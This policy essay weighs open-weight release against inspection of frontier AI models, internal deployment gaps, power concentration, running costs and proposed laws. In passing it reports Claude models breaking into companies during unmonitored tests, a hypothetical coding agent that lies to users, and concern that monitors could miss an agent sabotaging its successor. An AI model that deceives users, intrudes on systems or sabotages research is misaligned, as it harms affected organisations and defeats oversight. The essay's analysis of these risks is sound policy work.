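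Models used inside the companies may also have fewer safeguards than public ones. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said at a briefing in September that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*. He thought missing safeguards might have contributed to some recent incidents, though he didn't name one. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three companies during tests. A company may have to switch off filters to measure a model's full ability, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack, but switching off the monitoring too is harder to defend. Chan also suspects that the safety tests companies publish have not reflected where the models were really used. A company could report honestly on a public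 model while its staff used a similar one with much less protection.

Some internal models never become public. In August, Anthropic described one, called Model 2, that its employees were using heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and said it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Gold's proposed law would not cover such a model, or the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

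### Closing the gap

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* estimates how far Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its public ones, using a chart from METR's November study that places the models on a capability scale called AECI. From late February to late September, the average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Fable was unavailable. The estimate is rough and covers only one company, and points on the scale don't translate directly into danger. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so the real gap was wider if a smaller team had it earlier.

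Brinton would bar companies from using unreleased models in their internal research and development. This would let the public see how capable the models had become. Brinton thinks it would do little harm to the companies' revenue or to America's lead over China, but admits that it would not be enough by itself to pace AI development. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes a similar rule, under which a model could help build its successor only after the public had had access to it for at least 90 days.

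Neither proposal requires downloadable weights, so outsiders would mostly see only what customers see, though that can still reveal problems. If the coding agent lies once in 100,000 jobs, a few hundred employees may never notice, but some of its millions of users will run into it within days. Patel also expects the gap between companies' internal and public models to grow without a rule. Preparing a model for the public takes work on filters, cloud services and legal questions, which slows a company racing to build the next one. And as progress speeds up, a three-month delay means a larger difference in ability.

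One objection is that a model can be unsafe for the public and reasonably safe for research. If the worry is that a stranger will use it to make a pathogen, restricting it to vetted employees makes sense. Patel answers that if a company's monitors can't catch a user making a weapon, the company can't trust them to catch an agent sabotaging the next model. He is right about monitoring, but a filter for questions about viruses is very weak evidence of whether a model would sabotage research.

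His version also has a gap, because it would let Anthropic use Mythos for research as long as Fable, its public counterpart, was available. Outsiders would then study the version with the public safeguards while employees used Mythos. Both rules could tempt a company to release a model early so that its researchers could start using it.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes another approach, which avoids rewarding a hurried release. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90, employees could use that version only for safety testing. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash, so the auditor could later check, without holding the weights, that the model in use was the one registered. The auditor could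 not tell from the hash whether the safety tests were any good.

### Release compared with inspection

Amodei acknowledges a limit of company reports in a line that appears in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). He writes that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Releasing weights and admitting inspectors both reduce that control, in different ways.

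Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't choose who studies them. A student in Nairobi can repeat a Stanford experiment, find a mistake and publish it without asking anyone. But studying the weights reveals only what that model does. Outsiders can't use them to confirm that the company monitors its own agents or has fixed a security flaw, or to learn about the stronger model its employees may already be using.

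Inspectors can examine these things if the company lets them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This access is much more useful for studying deception than the polished answers of a paid service. But in its autumn study of Anthropic, METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

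Other researchers can't easily repeat an inspection either. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Someone who doubted the choice of method would need the underlying evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted. METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, so readers can tell which findings rest on evidence they can't see.

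Casper and colleagues describe a compromise called "de facto white-box" access. Auditors could run any procedure on a model, including probes and retraining, but could not copy its weights. The company might provide a special interface or a secure room, and contracts would forbid leaks. This would allow nearly every test for deception that downloaded weights allow, and it would work on internal models too. It would be slower than a free download, and somebody would have to decide which researchers to admit.

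The most open arrangement would share far more than weights. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for America and China to regulate frontier AI together. Under the plan, roughly speaking, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher could see and run any experiment that researcher could run. Outsiders could then trace the coding agent's lies to the training that caused them, even in a model that never went on sale. They could also copy everything else the company had learned, so the plan depends on an agreement between governments, and no company is likely to try it alone.

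Inspection needs much less agreement and has already started. In his second pacing essay, Amodei lists embedded evaluators as one of five elements he wants in a law on frontier AI. Such a law would stop a company from removing the evaluators after an unwelcome finding.

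## Whether open weights spread power

Inspectors can report on what a company does with its strongest models, but the company still owns them. Supporters of open weights want ownership to spread. Free models have given customers more suppliers and made it cheaper to build products on AI. They have done much less to change who can afford the chips or train the next model. A model that helps an American start-up may also help the Chinese state.

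### The exchange between Baker and Amodei

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts. He said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to Kahn, and the claim remains hearsay.

Baker and Sacks think that the more powerful and dangerous AI is, the stronger the reason to spread it widely. Sacks wrote that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". Baker expects businesses to adopt open models for the same reason they adopted open-source software, to avoid depending on one large vendor. According to Shortform's summary of the episode (2026), he forecast that open models would handle 80% of the volume of AI work at low profit margins, while frontier models would handle the other 20% but capture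 65% to 85% of the economic value. Baker thinks this would prevent any company from consolidating power over AI.

Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that Amodei replied on X on Saturday 15 August. Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate power regardless of the law because of scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute and data. Whoever can pay for the most compute therefore tends to have the best model. He grants that open weights help somewhat, but calls them "nowhere near a sufficient solution" because they shift power towards the owners of the most chips. He thinks these are roughly the same frontier companies, perhaps along with the hardware providers.

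He also denies that the only options are to concentrate AI through regulation or to distribute it widely. He argues that fair institutions can spread power too, much as courts protect a vulnerable person better than a mob does. He wants rules that constrain the frontier companies and still leave room for open models.

Baker's own forecast supports part of Amodei's case. If frontier models did a fifth of the work and took 65% of the value, they would earn about seven times as much per unit of work as open models. At 85% of the value, they would earn about 23 times as much. Customers would have plenty of alternatives for ordinary jobs, but most of the money would still go to a few companies. Whether that counts as preventing concentration depends on whether the concern is customers' dependence on those companies or the companies' wealth.

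### What changes at each layer

A hospital with an AI assistant relies on one company to design the chips, another to run the data centre, and others to train the model and build the product. Each has some power over the hospital, and open weights affect them very differently.

| Layer | Who has power there now | What free weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, a few other companies, and governments that control exports | Very little, though more people may want chips |
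| Data centres | Cloud companies and frontier companies | A cloud company can offer a strong model without training one |
| Training | Developers that can spend a fortune on one model | Others can adapt a finished model but may be unable to afford its successor |
| Models | The developer, which sets prices and can cut off users | Anyone with enough hardware can run a copy |
| Applications | Firms that build products on a model | They can change supplier or run the model themselves |
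| Customers | Buyers with a choice of products | They may get lower prices and more privacy |

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made an argument similar to Amodei's, although they are critics of the large AI companies. They accepted that open systems let people study, reuse and extend one another's work. But they argued that openness alone would not make the industry democratic, because a few companies would still control the computing power, the data and much of the software that developers use.

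The usual reply is that owning a copy of a model frees a customer from depending on a single supplier, which is valuable even if the chip market stays the same. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Kahn reports that this helped prompt the British government to study what losing access to American models would cost the country. The restriction would not have affected a British company running a downloaded model on its own machines.

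The reply is right about the model layer, and Widder and her colleagues can accept that without changing their argument. Britain's other plans suggest that officials also see the limits of open weights. They include £1.1 billion for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for sovereign AI, neither of which Britain would need if downloading a model were enough.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how expensive a "free" model can be to use. Its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of the model, explains that the company trained it to work with 4-bit weights, so it published the smaller version. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Most of the extra is probably scaling numbers, which the format stores alongside the weights,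 and parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights, under 4%, to process each token (a word or part of one). Nearly every layer of the model contains 896 specialised blocks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. This saves a lot of calculation but not much memory, because the next token may need different experts. For the model to run quickly, all of its weights have to fit in the chips' memory.

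Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and its newer B300 has 288. The table gives the fewest chips that could hold the weights, without allowing memory for anything else.

| Version of Kimi K3 | Approximate size | H200 chips | B300 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per weight | 2.8 terabytes | 20 | 10 |
| As released, mostly 4 bits | 1.56 terabytes | 12 | 6 |
| Compressed by outsiders to 2.5 bits | 0.9 terabytes | 7 | 4 |

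The chips also need memory for conversations in progress. A standard server with eight B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves roughly 0.7 terabytes for conversations. The compressed version, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, fits on a server with eight of the older H200s, though compressing a model this heavily usually makes it somewhat worse.

At an assumed rent of $5 an hour for each B300, one running copy of Kimi K3 would cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year, though real rents vary. A large hospital could afford that, unlike a village clinic.

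The clinic could instead pay a hosting company for each request. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven hosts already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If nine-tenths of the tokens were input, $350,000 would buy about 83 billion tokens a year, or very roughly 1,700 novels a day. Most organisations use far less, so they would save money by paying a host.

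Moonshot keeps some power over the hosts. Under the licence, a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. So Moonshot can bargain with most of the large companies that a small customer would rent from. This may be one reason the hosts charged the same price, though they may just have copied it on the first day.

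Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-5 and that xAI used 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4. It labels both estimates speculative. Assuming a B300 does 10^15 useful calculations a second, training GPT-5 would take 18 million chip-hours, which would cost about $92 million at $5 an hour. Training Grok 4 would cost about $690 million at the same rate. The eight chips that run Kimi K3 would need around 260 years to train GPT-5 and almost 2,000 to train Grok 4. A developer would also pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

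This supports Amodei's view of who gains from free weights. A cloud company with 100,000 B300 chips could run 12,500 copies of Kimi K3 at once, while a university with one server could run one. Both would have the same weights, but the cloud company would have far more power because it could set thousands of agents to work on a new drug or a political campaign. The university would have to choose what to use its one copy for.

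But one case in Epoch's estimates fits his view less well. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, with about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, roughly a ninth to a twelfth of what GPT-5 took and little more than 1% of what Grok 4 took. On the same assumptions, that would cost about $8 million. Yet Kimi K2.5, which came out about six months after those two models, scored 148 on Epoch's capability index, between Grok 4 at 147 and GPT-5 at 150. Having the most compute seems to give a company a lead that lasts months, and followers can then catch up for much less money.

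Followers may depend on the leaders for some of that saving. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. If catching up cheaply requires a stronger model to copy, the company that trains that model still has a power its followers lack, although it cannot easily charge for it.

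### How far open models trail

At its launch on 16 July, Kimi K3 beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that people see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The evaluation company Arena also ranked it above Claude Opus 4.8 for text. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

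Moonshot's own results were more mixed. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, almost the same as Fable 5 and Sol. On CritPt, a set of research problems in physics, it scored 23.4, while Sol scored 32.3. Kimi K3 had nearly caught up on common commercial tasks but was further behind on some of the hardest ones. Its weakness in the government hacking tests fits this pattern.

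The average lag of open models behind closed ones in 2026 depends a lot on the test. In May, Epoch AI put the best open models four months behind the best closed ones on its general index. The 8-point gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had estimated a three-month lag the previous October. Its *Open-weight models* also gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

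The differences may be partly because developers can train, deliberately or not, for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Someone choosing a model for an unusual job should probably trust the private tests more. For most purposes, four to eight months is a reasonable summary of the gap.

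All these figures exclude the companies' internal models, so the gap between what Anthropic's researchers have and what anyone can download is longer than four months.

The lag matters more for some jobs than for others. Sorting a clinic's post takes a fixed level of ability, and, as Toner observed, the hardware needed for a fixed level keeps getting cheaper. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics chip matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. For jobs like sorting post, open weights do spread power, even to people with very few chips. But a drug company racing a competitor, or an army facing another army, may need the best model available, and an open model six months behind may be little help.

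### Share of use and prices

There is no good estimate of what share of all AI work runs on open models. The available figures mostly compare open models with one another. For example, Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a crude measure of use, since a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, and some downloaded models are never used.

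Chinese models also lead the usage rankings on OpenRouter, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. But OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for the best price, and its rankings leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly, so they only weakly support Baker's 80% prediction.

Price comparisons vary just as widely. Martin Alderson, who writes about software, says in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that hosted open models generally cost less than a tenth as much as frontier models. But Tunguz (2026), an investor's analysis of July prices, found that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, though the cheapest, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. The largest discounts seem to apply mainly to smaller models, so a buyer who wants near-frontier performance saves less.

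A low price per token does not guarantee a low total cost either, because a weaker model may need more tokens or more attempts to finish the same job. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that when CAISI compared costs test by test, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Open models might also help people who never use them, by forcing closed companies to charge less. Alderson compares them to generic medicines. If OpenAI and its rivals all raised their prices fivefold overnight, he expects a huge number of customers would switch to open models, especially for easy tasks. That threat could hold prices down even if few customers left. He expects the companies to focus on keeping their models better than the free ones, so they can still charge more.

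This is plausible, but Alderson offers no data, and falling prices alone would not prove it. Willison notes that OpenAI's small closed model gpt-6-luna costs half as much as its predecessor. Competition from open models may be part of the reason, but so may better chips, a more efficient design or competition from Google. A better test would be whether, after a major open release, prices fall faster for closed models with a similar open rival than for those without one.

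Anthropic's revenue suggests that open models have not yet taken much business from the leading companies. According to Kahn, it rose from an annual rate of $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. Anthropic grew this fast even though free open models were only about four months behind for most of that time. It might have grown faster without them. Kimi K3's weights had also been available for less than three weeks at the time of the August figure, so they would hardly have affected it yet.

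### American companies and Chinese models

The clearest evidence about adoption comes from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees, who examined three American companies. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash told the committees that it had approved 25 families of Chinese models and used them more than trivially, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot.

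Anysphere's case is the best example of open weights spreading power between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding tools, so a start-up that relied entirely on their models would be buying its most important input from its competitors. Anysphere started from Moonshot's base model, which let it build a competitive model without paying for the most expensive stage of training.

The chairmen conclude that cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier explain most of the adoption. American developers offer little at the same price. In the latest ranking the committees consulted, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

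The chairmen see a repeat of what happened with Huawei. American telephone companies, mostly small rural ones, bought its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that AI models will be harder to remove, because companies can alter and rename them and build them into other products. That part of the comparison is fair, since the public learned where Composer 2 came from only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

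The comparison is weaker on dependence. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, and neither it nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so Alibaba has no account to close. DoorDash estimated that replacing a Chinese model in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. Six months is a substantial amount of work, but small compared with replacing radios on thousands of towers.

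A company that relies on free Chinese models is more exposed when it wants the next version. The chairmen note that some large users must negotiate under new licences, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, Airbnb could keep using its current Qwen models, but they would gradually fall behind, and the company might end up back with an American supplier.

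Developers also have some influence over companies that own copies of their models, because the copies keep the behavior the developers trained into them. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they also want the US to build its own open models, which would preserve the benefits for companies like Anysphere without the dependence on China.

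### Companies, states and citizens

Open weights have probably increased competition between companies, at least among those that build products and those that host models. But that is weak evidence about the balance of power between states. The same Moonshot model that helps Anysphere compete with Anthropic also helps China win customers abroad. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House committee, and researchers at a Chinese state academy have described the aim as lasting dependence on Chinese technology.

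China may also gain at home. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains that the Chinese idea of "general AI" stresses practical goals, such as higher factory output, more than matching the human mind. The commission, which advises Congress, thinks open models help China stay close to the frontier despite its shortage of chips. As Chinese factories and logistics firms adopt AI, they produce data that developers can use to improve it. On this view, China gains from wide use of its models even if they never become the world's best.

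Amodei is probably right that openness makes no difference to a model that China trains in secret for its army. But if Anthropic published Fable's weights, Chinese companies could copy and adapt the model the same day. Gold's law could therefore narrow the American lead while also weakening Anthropic's hold over American customers. Amodei clearly would not welcome that, though someone who distrusts both governments might.

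A smaller country such as Britain gains a second source of models if Chinese and American developers both publish weights. It still needs chips, which mostly come from companies subject to American export law. Open weights would protect it from suddenly losing access to Fable, but not from losing its supply of chips.

Political power, meaning the power of governments and wealthy companies over citizens, is the hardest of the three to judge because there is almost no direct evidence. Dissidents can run an open model on their own computers and keep their requests private, but a security service can use the same model to read everyone's messages, and no company can cut off its access. The dissidents may gain more from privacy than the security service does, since a government can often get a company to cooperate anyway, but the security service will have more chips to run the model on.

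Closed models give a government a different kind of control, because it can restrict access by dealing with only one company, as the American government did with foreign access to Fable 5. Sacks's fear of centralisation is reasonable here. Amodei's comparison with courts doesn't fully answer it, because a testing agency would have to be independent to protect anyone from the government that runs it. Downloadable weights make access restrictions much harder to enforce, but they wouldn't stop officials from using AI against the public. Preventing that would take laws on surveillance and courts willing to apply them.

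## Whether voluntary release would last, and whether a law requiring it would slow the race

Open weights protect customers from a supplier only as long as developers keep publishing good new models. A developer that has published one model can keep the next one closed, and several have. Gold's proposed law would remove that choice. He also expects the law to slow frontier development, but that depends on who pays for training and what they get in return.

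### Why companies give models away

Publishing weights can be good business, just as warning about danger can. A developer that has fallen behind may publish its weights to catch up. Mark Zuckerberg writes in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that people always want the most advanced model, or the most advanced one at a given price. The developer of the fifth-best model will therefore struggle to sell access to it, but may win many users by giving it away. Some of those users then improve it. By March 2026, people had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

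Other companies profit from free models because they sell something people need in order to use those models, which economists call a complement. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a technique for mining its own hard-to-reach ore. It can profit even if every rival copies the technique, because it still owns the ore. Nvidia is in a similar position, since people need chips to run a model no matter who trained it.

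Openness also helps with hiring. Bostrom notes that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because published work builds their reputations, and he thinks this matters most to the most talented young researchers. Finally, openness can win a company goodwill. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta hoped its return to openness would give it a political argument for support from users and the government.

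Many of the companies that signed the July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, sell complements.

| What the company sells | Some signatories | What it gains from free models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | More organisations buy hardware to run models |
| Cloud computing and hosting | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Together AI | It can sell access to a strong model without paying to train one |
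| Applications and online services | DoorDash, Notion, Replit, Zoom | A costly ingredient gets cheaper |
| A platform for sharing models | Hugging Face | More people use the platform |
| Its own models | Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Google | Users and goodwill, but also free competitors |

Artzi thinks Nvidia also has a defensive reason. If many companies train models, perhaps none will be strong enough to design its own chips. He also says that after the July attack, Hugging Face proposed a settlement in which OpenAI would provide what looked to him like a $100 million gift to Hugging Face's own platform. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, mainly sells access to closed models, so its position matches its interests about as closely as Nvidia's does.

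### What a release would reveal about a leader

Releasing weights would cost the leading company more than a follower, so it is a stronger sign that the company cares about more than money. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, it would put much of its revenue at risk. A start-up with a weaker model and few paying customers would lose little by publishing its weights, so even one that cared only about money might do it.

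We can infer much less from a leader's refusal to publish, because someone who fears that Fable could help a stranger engineer a virus has reason to keep it closed, and so does someone who only wants the revenue. Even if Amodei did publish it, he would mainly show that he believed in openness and was willing to lose money for it, not that he feared a catastrophe.

### OpenAI and Meta change their minds

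When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). The founders wanted AI to be distributed as widely "as is possible safely", according to the copy of the announcement in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, but the wording on OpenAI's own page is now only "as possible".

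Three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to his colleagues that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. Elon Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange eight years later, while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk. The quotation in its main text stops just before Sutskever says that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". UPI (2024) includes that remark.

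Sutskever also worried that if OpenAI gave everything away, someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware could use it to build an unsafe AI. The company's leaders expected almost from the start to become less open, partly out of fear, and in the meantime openness helped them hire. Greed alone therefore doesn't explain why the company changed course.

OpenAI's leaders also had a financial reason. In early 2017 they realised that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they expected to raise as a nonprofit. The company published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, then kept its main language models closed until it released gpt-oss in August 2025. By then Chinese developers were leading in open models, and Alderson ranks gpt-oss somewhere behind theirs. Because gpt-oss was weaker than the models OpenAI sold, giving it away put little of the company's income at risk.

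Meta has changed direction more often. It released its first Llama model in February 2023. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that Meta's business did not depend on keeping weights closed. If only Meta used Llama, he wrote, "we'd fare no better than the closed variants of Unix", which lost ground to the free Linux. But in April 2026 Meta launched its new model, Muse Spark, with closed weights, and Bender (2026), in *Zuckerberg Ate His Own Open-Source Manifesto*, quotes the Unix remark against him. Zuckerberg had hinted at the change in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta's shares rose 6% on the day of the closed launch, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), though investors may have been relieved that Meta had a competitive model.

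In August Meta reversed course, releasing some small open models called Muse Glimmer and promising the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta launched version 1.3 on 2 September and would not say whether it would ever open it. Meta released the promised weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that they were version 1.2. Meta had kept its promise, but by then version 1.2 was its second-best model.

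The release was still generous. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that can run on two Apple desktop computers. The licence lets many developers use it for free, but has "limited commercial terms".

Nolan thinks Meta may have returned to openness to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls Zuckerberg's August essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026), which has worked to destroy Meta's business model, also found the essay self-serving but reluctantly agreed with him about open AI.

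### Chinese developers close and reopen

Chinese companies went through a similar cycle within a few months. In spring 2026 Alibaba and Z.ai both launched closed models, because teams that train models "need to make money", according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. Alibaba kept its best Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 models closed, published smaller ones and began charging for its coding tool. Digital Today reports that a Qwen researcher thinks building the best flagship always comes first and releasing smaller, less competitive models is not urgent.

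Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was the strongest Chinese model on one widely used index, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Moonshot then released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on the same index, and published its weights in late July. On 13 August Alibaba published the weights of its new flagship, Qwen3.8, reports Lv (2026) in *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*. Alibaba kept its best model closed while it led at home and opened the next one after a rival overtook it. Two decisions by one company are a small sample, and Alibaba also has a cloud business that gains when people use Qwen. But as open Chinese models spread, Baidu, which had long preferred closed models, also began releasing some of its flagships openly, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

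A developer can also become less open by changing its licence. As Alderson explains, the licence for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 required companies with revenue above $20 million a month or more than 100 million monthly users to display the model's name in their product. Kimi K3's licence is stricter because it requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot. DeepSeek, by contrast, has loosened its terms.

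This history suggests that voluntary release will probably continue, because some companies behind the leaders will always have something to gain from it. But customers can't count on any particular developer to keep releasing its models, and the best models are the least likely to be released.

### Gold's law

Gold's law would apply to every company that offers models to the public, so he is not asking Anthropic to publish Fable while its competitors keep their models closed. He thinks Amodei might agree because Amodei has made sacrifices before, such as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and its support for export controls that shrink its market. Both examples are weak, because the settlement ended a lawsuit that might have cost Anthropic more, and controls on chip exports hold back its Chinese competitors.

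He expects that the rules Amodei wants would lead to regulatory capture. His own rule fits in one sentence, and he tells Amodei that "there's nothing in it to game or dodge". A start-up could obey it as easily as Anthropic could, by uploading a file.

Gold does not explain why this would slow anything down, but economics offers a possible explanation. When anyone can run the same model, hosting companies undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of chips and electricity. Customers benefit, but the developer can no longer charge enough to recover what it spent on training, so it has less reason to train the next model. Bostrom credits the economist Joseph Schumpeter with the general idea that a temporary monopoly makes existing inventions more expensive but generates profits that pay for new ones.

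The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion training a model that stays useful for a year. Customers use it to process a billion batches of a million tokens, and each batch costs $1 to run. While the developer is the only seller, it charges $5 a batch. Once others have the same model, competition brings the price down to $1.10, and the developer keeps a fifth of the customers.

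| | Nobody else has the model | Rivals get an equal copy after four months | Weights are public from the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income after running costs | $4 billion | $1.35 billion | $20 million |
| Result after paying for training | $2 billion profit | $650 million loss | $1.98 billion loss |

If the weights were public from the first day, the developer could afford to spend only $20 million on training. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year, the developer would have to wait just over four years to train the same model for that amount. Cheaper AI would attract more use, but even ten times as much use would earn the developer only $200 million.

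A company that released its models would still earn some income. Bostrom points out that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its originator often has a short monopoly even without legal protection. Zhang (2026) reports in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* that Alibaba set an overseas price of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens on 3 August, ten days before publishing the weights of Qwen3.8. The company evidently expected some people to keep paying for its service.

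A licence like Kimi K3's could also undo much of the law's effect. In the example above, a developer that collected a $2 fee on every batch, whoever ran it, would get back the full $2 billion it spent on training. Gold does not say whether his law would allow such fees. If it did, it might slow the race very little, and a law that banned them would have to be longer than one sentence.

### Other ways to pay for training

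A company can train a model for reasons other than selling access to it, such as selling more chips. In the example, lower prices might quadruple the use of AI, raising what customers spend on running the model from $1 billion a year to $4 billion. If a chip company kept a third of the extra $3 billion as profit, it would earn $1 billion, enough to pay half the cost of training the next model. It might hesitate because rival chip companies would also gain without paying anything. But Nvidia sells so many of the chips that training the model could still be worth the money.

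Google and Amazon could make a similar calculation about their cloud services, and Meta about its advertising. Gold's law would therefore hurt Anthropic and OpenAI most, since they depend on selling access. It might leave frontier development to companies with other large businesses, so it could concentrate power even if it slowed progress.

Governments could also pay for model development, and an army that wants a better model for its drones does not need to recover the cost from customers. China's government may already be supporting its developers, as Artzi suspects, and an American law would not stop that support.

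A frontier company could also stop offering its best model to the public. Gold exempts internal and research models, though he notes that governments could still get access to them. Suppose the $2 billion model would earn $3 billion a year if the company used it privately to design drugs. Under Gold's law, selling access would earn almost nothing, so the company would train the model and keep it for itself, and could also use it to help build a better one. Zuckerberg, who wants more open models, thinks the most dangerous possibility is that leading companies train powerful models "and keep them for themselves", and Gold's law would give them a reason to do so.

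Legislators would also have to decide what counts as offering a model to the public. A company might license one privately to 200 large customers, or sell finished drug designs without giving anyone access to the model that made them, and the law might or might not cover either. Companies would look for ways around each definition, and Gold's simple rule would start to become more complicated, as he predicts other people's rules will.

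### A slower race or a closer one

If every company could start from the best public model, nobody would stay far ahead for long. Bostrom worries that closer competition when very advanced AI is about to arrive would make it more likely that a company cannot win if it uses any safety method that takes time or limits performance. For example, a company with a six-month lead can spend two months on safety tests and still be four months ahead. If its lead is one month, the same tests put it behind.

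Bostrom was mainly considering openness about code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Weights reveal less about how to train a successor, so followers might not catch up completely. But a strong enough published model could help them do the research.

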